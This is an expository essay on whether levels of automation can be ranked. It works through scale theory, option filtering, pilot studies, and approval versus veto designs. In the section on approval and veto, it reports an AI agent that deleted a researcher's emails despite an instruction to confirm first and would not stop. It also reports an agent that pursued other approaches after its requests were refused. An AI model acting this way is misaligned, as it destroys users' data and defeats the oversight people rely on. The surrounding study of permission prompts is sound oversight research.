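# Whether levels of automation form an ordinal scale

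## The ten levels and what it means to rank them

Most automation takes over part of a job and leaves the rest to a person. An autopilot holds the heading a pilot has chosen. Air traffic control software can detect two aircraft on a collision course and leave the controller to separate them. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use a numbered *level of automation* to describe how a human and a computer divide a task. The best-known set has ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts, ignoring the human. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out the first version in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and later authors have shortened, reworded and sometimes renumbered it.

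A researcher who tests one design at level 3 and another at level 7 can call the second "more automated". Someone reviewing thirty experiments can average their levels, or fit a line that predicts the operator's workload from the level. Whether any of this makes sense depends on what the numbers stand for. Bus route numbers, for example, only identify the routes, so a higher number doesn't mean more of anything.

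A ranking needs at least an *ordinal scale*, whose numbers show order but not distance. Much of the writing about automation assumes that the levels form one. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, a magazine article for pilots and controllers, reads much of the research as favouring "some intermediate level" between full automation and full human control. A level can be intermediate only if the levels have an order. However, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the levels are not ordinal at all.

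### The 1978 table

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank wrote their 188-page report at MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory. It reviews the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. These vehicles are *teleoperators*, machines that a person controls from a distance and that have sensors and some means of moving or handling things. In the 1970s, divers were working near depths where the job became very dangerous and expensive. A teleoperator could go deeper, but its arm was slower and clumsier than a diver's hands.

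A robot that did the whole job alone would have been attractive, but Sheridan and Verplank judged that nobody yet knew how to build one, so they looked for ways to get some of the benefit without it. One was *supervisory control*, in which a person hands tasks to a machine and then watches over it. The other was the set of levels, which described the possible designs between manual and fully automatic. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they also wanted to counter the popular notion that a system either is automated or is not. Critics later complained that the levels gave designers no guidance on which one to pick. Sheridan replies in the book that the 1978 report was never intended to give any.

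In the report, the levels fill a three-page table, the *original table*. Each row briefly describes a level and lists what the human does in one column and what the computer does in another, with arrows between the two. Johnson and colleagues list the six functions that appear in those columns. To illustrate them, suppose a mechanical arm has to close a valve on a pipe and could approach it from several sides.

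- *Request options*: the human asks the computer for possible approaches.
- *Get options*: someone, human or computer, works out what the approaches are.
- *Select action*: someone picks one.
- *Approve action*: the human agrees to the computer's pick.
- *Start action*: someone sets the arm going.
- *Tell*: the computer reports what it did.

Getting options, selecting and starting are work on the valve, and either the human or the computer can do them. Requesting, approving and telling are communication between the two, in which only the human requests and approves, and only the computer tells. Johnson and colleagues infer from this an unstated assumption behind the table, that a human initiates the activity and has some duty to monitor it. They also complain that the table mixes "apples and oranges" by putting task work and teamwork on one scale, which matters a good deal when comparing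 the levels.

The table is titled "Levels of automation in man-computer decision making for a single elemental decisive step", so a level applies to one decision. Closing the valve can be at level 7 while steering the vehicle to the pipe is at level 2. The vehicle as a whole has no level unless somebody invents a rule for combining the levels of its separate decisions.

Johnson and colleagues show that a machine's level of automation depends on the size of the step being considered. Their example is the cars in the Urban Challenge, a contest in which driverless vehicles had to find their way over a set course. The cars were built for full autonomy on that task but might be far from autonomous at fetching the groceries. Some could follow a road but could not cope with traffic, which makes them half-automated drivers or fully automated road-followers, depending on how one describes the job.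 Almost any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task. Two designs can therefore be compared by level only when both do the same step.

Sheridan and Verplank expected that, as computers improved, machines would replace certain human functions while the demands on others grew, increasing the need for good interaction between people and machines. On this view, a higher level of automation does not simply measure how much the person has stopped doing.

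### The condensed list

Most later authors print a *condensed list* of ten one-line levels rather than three pages of columns and arrows. They usually print the list as given by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The wording is older than that paper. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, prints nearly the same ten lines and credits them to a 1992 work by Sheridan.

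The original table describes the levels differently. Designing Buildings' *Automation*, an entry in a construction-industry wiki, paraphrases all ten. It gives no source for its wording, so it should be read with some caution, but it is consistent with the descriptions of levels 6 and 8 that Johnson and colleagues reproduce. The table below compares paraphrases of the two versions.

| Level | Condensed list | Description in the original table, after Designing Buildings |
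|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help; the human decides and acts | The human does the task, then hands it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer lays out all the options | The computer helps to work out the options |
| 3 | The computer cuts the options to a few | The computer also makes a recommendation, which the human may ignore |
| 4 | The computer puts forward one option | The computer selects an action; the human decides whether it happens |
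| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion once the human agrees | The computer selects, and acts if the human approves |
| 6 | The computer will act unless the human objects within a limited time | The computer selects, and informs the human, who can still cancel |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always reports | The computer acts and reports |
| 8 | The computer acts and reports only if asked | The computer acts and reports only if asked |
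| 9 | The computer acts and reports only if it decides to | The computer acts and reports only if it judges that the human should know |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores the human | The computer decides whether to act at all, and whether to report |

The two columns agree closely from levels 5 to 9 and differ more elsewhere. In the older wording, the machine carries out the action even at level 1, which is natural for an undersea teleoperator because the human operator can't reach the valve to turn it. Level 3 is a shortlist in one column and a recommendation in the other, so two studies that both report "level 3" may have tested different kinds of help. At level 10 in the older wording, the machine also decides whether to do anything, which it does at no other level in that column.

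Condensing the original table also removed the human's column and the arrows between functions. The computer is the subject of nearly every line in the condensed list, so a reader has to infer what the person does from what the computer doesn't do. The arrows showed which functions had to wait for others. For instance, the computer starts the action because the human has approved it. Johnson and colleagues describe the arrows as a small causal diagram.

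The third loss, a footnote saying that other variations were possible, bears most directly on ranking. It makes the ten rows look more like a selection from a larger set of designs than the complete set. Johnson and colleagues construct one such variation, in which the computer selects an action, informs the human in time to stop it, and afterwards reports what it did only if the human asks. This combines level 6 with the reporting of level 8. Engineers could build such a system, but the condensed list has no number for it.

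The words joining the levels also changed. In Inagaki's printing, levels 2 to 9 form a single sentence, and two of the joins use "and": the computer offers a full set of options *and* narrows them down; it suggests one *and* carries it out if the human approves. Elsewhere the joining word is *or*. The version that Johnson and colleagues print drops both "ands". An "and" means that the higher level keeps what the lower one had and adds something, which is a very good reason to rank it higher. If the levels are joined by "or", one arrangement replaces another, and ranking them requires an argument that the replacement is more automated.

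The number of levels also varies. Sheridan's 2014 article lists nine, omitting the one at which the computer decides whether to report, so the level at which the computer ignores the human becomes 9 instead of 10. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a reference page for oil and gas engineers, has a "revised" version with eight. At level 8 of that version, the computer does everything by itself, while at level 8 of the condensed list, it answers when asked. Readers therefore can't learn much from "level 8" in a paper unless the author names the list.

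The scope of the list has also changed. The 1978 title covered one step, but MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reprints the list from the 2000 paper as "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection", which covers one kind of function. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguish four kinds of function and describe a continuum of levels "from low to high" within each. Copies of the list often have "high" printed next to 10 and "low" next to 1. Johnson and colleagues observe that nobody has shown the order these labels imply. They also say that researchers have stretched the levels from a single decision to all the activity of whole teams of people and machines. They suggest this may be why Sheridan wrote in 2000 that the level descriptions had, surprisingly, been "taken more seriously than were expected".

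### What kind of number a level might be

The usual vocabulary for this question comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. In 1946, after a British scientific committee had argued for years over whether anyone could measure a sensation, Stevens published a short article in *Science*, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. It sorts scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing any of the information in them.

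| Scale | Everyday example | Changes that lose nothing | Statistics that become meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Bus routes | Any swap that keeps different things different | Counts, the most common value |
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Any change that keeps the order | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Changing the zero and the size of the unit | Mean, standard deviation, ordinary correlation |
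| Ratio | Weight | Changing the size of the unit only | Statements such as "twice as heavy" |

Each scale also permits the statistics of the scales above it in the table. Textbooks now usually add rank correlations, which compare two orderings, to the ordinal row.

A numerical example shows the reason for the restriction on means. Suppose one laboratory has tested three designs, at levels 2, 6 and 10, and another has tested three designs, all at level 5. The first has the higher mean, 6 against 5. Now suppose someone argues that the step from 4 to 5 should count as five ordinary steps, because level 5 is the first at which the computer carries out the action itself. Levels 5 to 10 then become 9 to 14, and the order of the levels is unchanged. The first laboratory's designs are now at 2, 10 and 14, with a mean of about 8.7, which is lower than the second laboratory's mean of 9. The first laboratory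 still has the higher median, which was 6 against 5 and is now 10 against 9. If the levels are only ordinal, they give no basis for choosing between the two numberings, so which laboratory has the higher mean depends on the choice of labels. Regression slopes have the same problem, because "workload falls by three points per level" has a fixed meaning only if all the steps between levels are equal.

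Not everyone accepts the prohibition on averaging ordinal numbers. Stevens conceded that researchers routinely take such means and often learn something from them. The statistician Frederic Lord went further in 1953, with a parable about a professor who sells shirt numbers to football players. The first-year team complains that its numbers are too low, and a statistician tests the complaint by computing means, although shirt numbers are nominal. The calculation is sensible, and Lord used it to argue that a statistical test does not depend on what the numbers measure.

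That seems right as far as it goes, but the players were asking about the numbers themselves. Someone who regresses workload on level wants to learn about automation, so it matters what the numbers measure. The dispute between Stevens and Lord is of limited help here, because people who argue over means of ordinal data, such as answers on a five-point questionnaire, usually agree that the answers have an order. With levels of automation, the order itself is in doubt, and if it fails, the median is no more valid than the mean.

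### Ranking things that differ in more than one way

A set of designs can be ranked from least to most automated only if two conditions hold. First, any two designs must be comparable, meaning that either one is more automated than the other or they are equally automated. Second, the comparisons must not be circular. If A is more automated than B, and B is more automated than C, then C cannot be more automated than A.

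Both conditions hold automatically for a single quantity, such as weight. They are hard to meet when the things compared differ in several respects, as job offers do. Two offers might differ in pay and hours, for example, and we can assume that more pay and fewer hours are both better.

| Job | Pay per year | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| A | £40,000 | 35 |
| B | £36,000 | 40 |
| C | £48,000 | 45 |
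| D | £45,000 | 32 |

Job A pays more than job B and has shorter hours, so A *dominates* B. In general, one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. For automation, one design dominates another if it is at least as automated on every dimension and more automated on at least one. Dominance is useful because it doesn't require weighing pay against hours, so two people who disagree about the value of free time will still agree that A is better than B.

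Job C pays more than A but asks for longer hours, so neither dominates the other and the two are *incomparable*. They are not tied, because an extra £100 a year would then make A the better job, whereas A with the extra £100 still has lower pay and shorter hours than C. More facts about the jobs' pay and hours would not settle the order. Ranking them requires an exchange rate between money and time, which differs from person to person. A pays more per hour, at about £22 against £20.50, but a person with a large mortgage may well take C.

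Job D dominates A, and A dominates B, so the three form a *chain*, a set in which every pair can be ranked by dominance. Members of a chain can properly be called higher or lower than one another. Job C cannot be ranked against any of the other three because it has both the best pay and the longest hours, so dominance does not rank all four jobs.

Calling an option better when it wins on more dimensions than it loses can make more options comparable, but it breaks the other condition because the ranking can form a cycle. Suppose we add commute as a third dimension and compare three new jobs, P, Q and R. On pay, the order from best to worst is P, Q, R. On hours it is Q, R, P, and on commute it is R, P, Q. Then P beats Q on pay and commute, Q beats R on pay and hours, and R beats P on hours and commute. Each job loses to another, so none is best. Dominance often leaves options unranked, but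 it cannot produce such a cycle. If D is at least as good as A on every dimension, and A is at least as good as B on every dimension, then D is at least as good as B on every dimension, so B cannot beat D.

Under these definitions, each of the six functions can be treated as a switch with two positions, one more automated than the other. Each step up a chain must move at least one switch towards automation and none back, so a chain has at most six steps and seven designs. The original table has ten levels, so either some of them are incomparable or the table relies on finer differences than who performs which function. It does rely on some finer differences, because levels 7, 8 and 9 all have a computer that acts and can report, and they differ only in what triggers the report. It is not obvious which trigger should count as more automated, since a computer that does not report does less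 work than one that does, yet the table gives it the higher number.

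## Levels 1 to 4: who produces the options and who chooses

At the first four levels of the condensed list, the human chooses. At level 1 the human also has to think of the options. The computer presents all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4.

Only two of the six functions in the original table, *get options* and *select action*, matter for these levels. Moving from level 1 to level 2 transfers *get options* from the human to the computer. In the condensed wording, levels 3 and 4 transfer neither function. The computer still gets the options and the human still selects, but at each level the computer discards more options before the human selects.

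### What the computer does at each step

Suppose a storm blocks a flight's planned route and there are ten ways around it. At level 2, the computer has to find all ten, which takes a map and some rules about where aircraft can fly. At level 3, it also has to pick the best three, so it needs a measure for comparing them, such as predicted delay. At level 4, it uses the same measure to pick only the best one. A program that can list the best three routes can already do this, so moving from level 3 to level 4 adds almost no work for the computer, although the pilot sees two fewer routes.

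The pilot's work doesn't shrink as steadily. Ten routes take longer to compare than three. A single suggestion takes no time to accept, but a pilot who wants to judge how good it is needs an alternative to compare it with, and has to come up with one without help, as at level 1.

The "full set" at level 2 also contains only the options that the software can represent. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports a test of software in which pilots drew a route by clicking on navigation points. Pilots can normally also ask to fly directly from one place to another, but the software could not draw such a route, so it excluded those options before anyone filtered the set.

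### The power to leave options out

Johnson and colleagues doubt that getting options is always a lesser job than selecting one, even though it looks that way. They consider a case where whoever gets the options can also filter them, and the person choosing has no other way of knowing what the options were. They ask, "Who holds the power in this relationship?" They leave the question open, but we can work through it with the ten routes.

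The computer might rank the routes by predicted delay and show the pilot the best three. It calculates the delays as if the weather forecast were certain, but the pilot has good reason to think that one storm will fade and another will grow.

| Route | Delay the computer predicts | Delay the flight would really have | On the shortlist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 8 minutes | 19 minutes | Yes |
| X | 10 minutes | 9 minutes | Yes |
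| Y | 12 minutes | 11 minutes | Yes |
| Z | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | No |
| The other six | 20 minutes or more | 14 minutes or more | No |

A pilot who judges the weather perfectly and picks from the computer's shortlist of W, X and Y will take X and lose 9 minutes. Route Z would have delayed the flight by only 5 minutes, but the computer left it off the shortlist, so even a perfect judge of the weather can't choose it. The pilot's choice still affects the delay, because a careless choice of W would lose 10 minutes more than X.

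We can roughly compare the computer's and the pilot's shares of the decision by how much each reduces the number of routes. The computer cuts ten routes to three, dividing the number by about 3.3, and the pilot cuts three to one, dividing it by 3, so by this measure their influence is almost equal. If the computer had cut a hundred routes to three, it would have divided the number by about 33, and the pilot would still have divided it by 3. Offering "a few" options can therefore leave the human with about half of the decision or much less, depending on how many options there were to start with.

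Counting routes makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it gives every route equal value. Six of the seven discarded routes were worse than X and Y, and removing them simply saved the pilot reading time. Only the loss of Z mattered. A filter that drops only bad options is convenient, but the pilot can't tell from the shortlist alone whether this filter does that.

The argument also depends on Johnson and colleagues' condition that the person choosing has no other source of options. A pilot who has flown the region for twenty years may think of Z unprompted, but someone choosing among thousands of possible drug combinations probably would not. When the condition holds, the people who decided how the computer should rank the options have most of the power, since the computer only applies their rule.

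### Binding and non-binding offers

The condensed list doesn't specify whether the human may choose an option the computer didn't offer, or whether the human can inspect the options the computer discarded. A design can allow either one, both or neither, and the pilot's position is different in each case.

| | The pilot can inspect the discarded routes | The pilot cannot inspect them |
|---|---|---|
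| The pilot may go outside the shortlist | Can find Z and fly it | Can fly Z only after thinking of it unaided |
| The pilot may not go outside it | Can see that Z exists, but has to fly W, X or Y | Has to fly W, X or Y, and may never learn of Z |

An offer is *binding* if the human may not choose outside it. The argument about power applies fully in the bottom right cell and barely applies in the top left, where the shortlist does little more than sort the options. In the bottom left cell, the pilot cannot avoid the loss but knows about it and can complain to whoever maintains the software.

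An older wording of the levels partly fills the gap. *Levels of Automation in Testing*, a page by the software-testing company Functionize, reproduces a version that it credits to a 1980 paper by Sheridan. At level 2 of this version, the human "may ignore" the alternatives. At level 3, the computer offers a restricted set and the human decides which to carry out, with no mention of ignoring the set. At level 4, the computer offers a restricted set and also suggests one member of it. If the page copied the wording correctly, the suggestion at level 4 is added to the restricted set, whereas in the condensed list it replaces the set.

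That replacement can give the human more freedom at the higher level. A binding shortlist of W, X and Y is level 3 and leaves the pilot three routes. If the designer replaces it with a non-binding suggestion of W, which is level 4, the pilot may reject the suggestion and fly any of the ten routes.

Giving the pilot more freedom can make the flight better or worse. With the binding shortlist, a competent pilot takes X and loses 9 minutes. With the free suggestion, the same pilot might think of Z and lose 5 minutes, or might be busy, accept W and lose 19. Which design works better depends on how often people reject bad advice.

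*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects more generally that the ten-level list suggests more automation must mean less human control. The paper treats automation and human control as separate dimensions. Level 2 supports this objection, because the computer does much more than at level 1 and the pilot may still fly any route.

### Pilots with a suggested route

Layton, Smith and McCoy gave 30 airline pilots a simulated flight-planning task. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and each planned a route around bad weather in four cases. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three designs.

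- *Sketching*: the pilot drew routes on a map, and the computer worked out fuel, arrival times and the best altitudes.
- *On request*: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- *Automatic*: the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem, assuming that the pilot wanted no turbulence and no rain.

Sketching is close to level 1, and the automatic design, which offers a non-binding suggestion, is close to level 4. Every pilot could draw any route the software allowed.

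In the first case, the computer's route passed close to a storm on its northern side. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with computer-generated routes chose it, compared with two of the ten who sketched their own. Six of the sketchers flew further from the storm. All these routes were reasonable, but the pilots reached them differently. Four sketchers, but none of the other 20 pilots, drew routes on both sides of the storm. Drawing a route leg by leg made the sketchers zoom in on the point where the shorter route turned towards the storm, and several then wondered aloud whether the forecast might be wrong.

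In the second case, four sketchers went south, into headwinds, and used about 3% more fuel than they needed. All but one of the 20 pilots with access to a computer-generated route went north. Here the filtering helped pilots avoid a mistake, partly because three of the sketchers never looked at the winds.

In the third case, the researchers chose weather that would make the computer's first suggestion a poor one. The software treated the forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe storms, although a better route was available to the west. One sketcher, three pilots in the on-request group and four in the automatic group chose the eastern route.

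Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes of more than one kind in detail, compared with five of the sketchers and three in the on-request group, so the automatic group does not seem to have accepted the computer's suggestion without thinking. Some pilots drew the western route, saw moderate turbulence near the end of it, rejected it for that reason alone and fell back on the computer's route. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen. These pilots treated the suggestion as the default and examined it less closely than the western route.

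The best-known result of the experiment, the difference between one pilot in ten and four in ten, is statistically weak. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.30, so chance could easily have produced the gap. The evidence for a difference in the first case is much stronger, with a reported p-value below 0.004. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a suggestion changes which options people consider, but only weak evidence that it makes them choose bad ones.

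In the third case, pilots also had a kind of control that the levels leave out. They could change the rule the software used to reject routes, although they could not see every route it rejected. If a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light rain, the computer proposed the western route instead.

Layton and colleagues propose showing the best route on each side of the storm, so that the pilot has to compare real alternatives. That would move the design from level 4 to level 3. They also warn designers that users may fixate on the computer's set of options and overlook a better one outside it, which is the filtering argument again.

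### When the shortlist is binding

The pilots could always refuse the computer's route. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested what happens when people can't. They recruited 2,751 people online, who made 194,407 choices about what was in blurred or distorted photographs, picking from 16 labels such as "bear" and "bicycle". Working alone, people were right 76% of the time, and an image-recognition program was right about 85%.

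The program scores all 16 labels for each picture, and the system shows the person only those that pass a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using 120 pictures whose correct labels they knew, so they could choose, for example, one that kept the correct label on the shortlist for about 95% of pictures. A stricter threshold gives shorter lists, which people find easier, but drops the correct label more often. In the binding version, anyone whose shortlist lacks the correct label is certain to be wrong. The non-binding version added an "Other" button that let people pick any of the remaining labels.

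The binding version gave higher accuracy at every competitive threshold, even though the button offers a way out when the computer has dropped the right answer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by comparing two counts from the non-binding version. People found the correct label outside the shortlist less often than they got the answer wrong when the correct label was on it. The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of the button, because the second count includes people who picked a wrong label from the shortlist, which a binding list would not have prevented. The difference in accuracy doesn't depend on this explanation.

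Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, applied the idea to a task with many decisions in a row. In their game, a fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles, and on each turn the player puts out one burning tile. An AI system scores the burning tiles from 0 for the worst choice to 1 for the best. The player may choose only tiles whose scores lie within a set distance of the top score, and the other burning tiles stay visible but faded. A distance of 1 makes every burning tile available, while a distance of 0 usually leaves only the tile with the highest score.

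The researchers had 1,600 people play ten games each, with different distances. At the best distance, around 0.1, players did about 30% better than people with a free choice and 2.3% better than the AI playing alone. The score essentially counts the tiles lost to the fire, so if people playing freely lost 100 tiles, the AI would lose about 72 and people with the best shortlist about 70. Almost all of the improvement came from the filtering, and the human's choice added a small but real amount.

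Both results come from tasks in which the computer was better than the people. In such tasks, a binding shortlist mostly stops people from making mistakes. The reverse was true in Layton and colleagues' third case, because experienced pilots knew something about summer storms in Texas that the software did not account for. If the software had forced them to take its first suggestion, all ten pilots in the automatic group would have flown the poor route, instead of four. Neither pair of results shows what a person gains just by seeing the discarded options. The "Other" button let people see the remaining labels and also let them choose one.

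### Counting the alternatives left in view

One fair defence of the order of the first four levels is that they can be read as describing how many alternatives the computer shows, rather than power or freedom. In the route example, the computer shows ten routes at level 2, three at level 3 and one at level 4. A count is a single quantity, so it puts these three levels in order.

The forest game shows that such an order can rest on more than the number of options. Within a single turn, increasing the permitted distance can add tiles to the available set but never remove any, so each larger set contains all the smaller ones. A player with a larger set can do everything a player with a smaller set can do, and more. That makes the order firmer than one based only on counting, which would rank five tiles above three even if the two sets had no tiles in common.

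Level 1 is awkward for this reply. The computer shows no options there, so ranking levels by the number shown would place it beyond level 4. Ranking them by the number hidden would tie levels 1 and 2, because the computer hides none at either. Separating those two requires a different criterion, who produced the options. The order also depends on there being enough options. If there are only two ways round the storm, the full set at level 2 is the same as the "few" at level 3.

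Counting the alternatives shown also leaves out whether the offer is binding, meaning that the person must choose from what the computer offers. A binding shortlist of three shows more alternatives than a single non-binding suggestion but permits fewer choices, so the two designs can't be ranked when both facts count. If every offer is binding, or if none is, levels 2, 3 and 4 can be ranked in order. An experimenter who reports "level 3" or "level 4" therefore also has to report whether people could refuse what the computer offered.

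## Levels 5 and 6: approval before action or time to veto it

From level 5 upwards, the computer carries out the action as well as selecting it. Suppose the software in the storm example has selected route W and can send it straight to the autopilot. At level 5, it waits for the pilot's approval before sending it. At level 6, it announces the route and sends it after a limited time, the *veto window*, unless the pilot objects. The same program could select the same route in both designs.

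| The pilot's response | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | The aircraft takes route W | The aircraft takes route W |
| Refuses in time | The aircraft keeps its old route | The aircraft keeps its old route |
| Gives no answer in time | The aircraft keeps its old route | The aircraft takes route W |

Levels 5 and 6 lead to different routes only when the pilot doesn't answer in time, so the change from 5 to 6 matters most for pilots who are busy or unsure.

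Aviation researchers call level 5 *management by consent* and level 6 *management by exception*. *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009) quotes a definition of management by exception from Charles Billings, a writer on cockpit automation: the automation can perform all the actions the mission requires and "performs them unless the manager takes exception".

The level numbers for consent and exception depend on the list. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, uses the condensed list and puts consent at level 5 and exception at level 6. Reynolds matches the terms to a different ten-level list, by David Kaber and Mica Endsley, with consent at levels 6 and 7 and exception at levels 8 and 9. A "level 6" system therefore waits for approval if the number comes from Kaber and Endsley's list, but acts unless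 vetoed if it comes from the condensed list.

### How long the veto window lasts

At level 6, the human has a "restricted time" to veto the action, but the condensed list doesn't specify how long. The level therefore covers designs with veto windows of different lengths. As the window shrinks towards zero, the human loses any chance to object, and the design approaches level 7, where the computer acts first and reports afterwards. If the window grows without limit and the human has a button for agreeing early, the computer in practice waits for an answer, as at level 5. This is a good reason to put level 6 between levels 5 and 7, but designs within level 6 can still differ a great deal.

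Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operator needs 20 seconds on average to review an action, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and long ones increasingly rare. The share of reviews that finish within a veto window of *w* seconds is 1 − e^(−*w*/*m*), where *m* is the mean review time in seconds. With a 10-second window, 39% of reviews finish in time (1 − e^(−0.5)), and with a 60-second window, 95% do (1 − e^(−3)).

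Now suppose the operator gets a second task, which doubles the mean review time to 40 seconds.

| Veto window | Reviews finished, mean of 20 seconds | Reviews finished, mean of 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 39% | 22% |
| 30 seconds | 78% | 53% |
| 60 seconds | 95% | 78% |
| 120 seconds | Over 99% | 95% |

With the 60-second window, the share of actions that go ahead before the operator has finished checking them rises from 5% to 22%. The automation has not changed and is still at level 6. To bring the share back to 5%, the designer would have to double the window as well.

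At level 5, the reviewer can finish every review, but the work has to wait. Reviews take 40 seconds on average, and about one in twenty takes more than two minutes. If the storm is close, a delay that long may do more harm than a slightly poor route.

The exponential distribution is convenient but unrealistic, because it makes very short reviews the most common. A real operator needs some minimum time to read the message, so a real 10-second window could be worse than it appears in the table. Operators may also hurry when they can see a countdown, which would let them finish more reviews in time but might make those reviews worse.

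### Stopping an action

In the original table, the computer at level 6 informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", whereas the condensed list allows only a "restricted time". Johnson and colleagues point out that the original wording requires a stop function, which is not among the table's six functions. Approval is one of the six, but level 6 doesn't require it.

This omission affects the ranking. At level 6, the human no longer has to approve actions, as at level 5, but has to watch for ones that need stopping. Someone who compares the two levels by the six functions will count the removal of the approval task but miss the added monitoring.

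A veto is also harder to engineer than a refusal. When a human refuses at level 5, the computer just continues to do nothing, but a veto has to reach the machine before the window closes, and the machine has to act on it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a failure of both kinds of control in an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as sorting email. A safety researcher told the agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to. The researcher had asked for level 5 in ordinary language, with no separate mechanism to enforce it.

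### Approval without a proper check

Level 5 prevents unwanted actions only if people examine what they approve, and users of AI agents often don't. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' requests for permission, suggests that people who approve repeatedly may be acting from habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving, rather than from growing trust.

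*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap. Some users turn on a "YOLO mode", which allows every action without asking, because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The agent is then no longer at level 5. Other users read the prompts but learn little from them. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain any code. The reports show two ways in which actions can be approved without meaningful review, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

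Yan measured how often people approved actions they hadn't asked for. 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused each action themselves. A language model reviewed the actions for a second group. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

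The people who set rules chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, so most decisions came back to them. Each person set four rules, so the group must have had 35 members, who faced 245 unrequested actions between them. The agent carried out 148 of these, or about 60%, and the users had personally approved 133 of the 148. The group that had to approve each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more, which implies that roughly 40% of unrequested actions were still carried out.

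The people with standing rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved every action, an average of 10.9 against 18, yet they approved more of the unrequested actions, so prompt fatigue doesn't easily explain the difference. The groups differed in several other ways, as Yan notes, so the experiment can't identify the cause. It suggests, though, that showing people fewer prompts won't by itself make them read each one more carefully.

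A level applies to a single step, so even a careful refusal at level 5 stops only that step and leaves the agent free to propose a different one with the same result. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then continued with another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit.

### Pilots who could have refused

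Trained professionals also approve actions that they should refuse. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have caught before letting the automation proceed.

In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) distinguish two kinds of conflict. In a *goal conflict*, the clearance is wrong, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an *implementation conflict*, the clearance is fine, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the task in an undesirable way.

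The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to refuse the action or intervene. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. A pilot checking for the expected changes can confirm all of them and still overlook an extra one. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

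Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots' high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation were both associated with missed conflicts. Telling pilots to be more suspicious of the automation would therefore not obviously help.

Some pilots flew with a system that automatically loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers. According to Olson's *Risks of Cockpit Automation*, they knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot, although it was following the clearance.

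These experiments show that pilots can consent to bad actions, but they don't show that a veto would work better, because a pilot who can't spot a bad action before approving it can't veto it either. More time to look would help with conflicts that pilots missed because they were hurrying, but less with those they missed because the display didn't make them visible.

### When a veto gives more control than approval

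Suppose a busy operator properly checks only half of the requests at level 5 and approves the rest unread. If a proper check always catches a bad action, half of the bad actions go ahead. At level 6, the same operator has 60 seconds to veto each action and takes 40 seconds on average to review one. If the operator starts a check on every action, 78% of the checks finish in time and 22% of the bad actions go ahead. In this case, the human has more control in practice at level 6 than at level 5.

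The result depends on the operator starting more checks at level 6 than at level 5. If the operator started checking only half of the actions at each level, the deadline would cut off some of the checks at level 6, and the operator would stop 39% of the bad actions, against 50% at level 5. The veto does better only if the operator starts checking more than about 64% of the actions. With a 10-second window, it can't do better, because only 22% of checks finish in time even if the operator starts every one.

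Operators might plausibly check more at level 6 than at level 5, or less. At level 5, an unanswered request holds up the work, which puts pressure on the operator to approve it. At level 6, routine actions go ahead without a response, so the operator can spend the time on doubtful ones. But level 6 doesn't require the operator to look at anything, so they could just as easily pay less attention.

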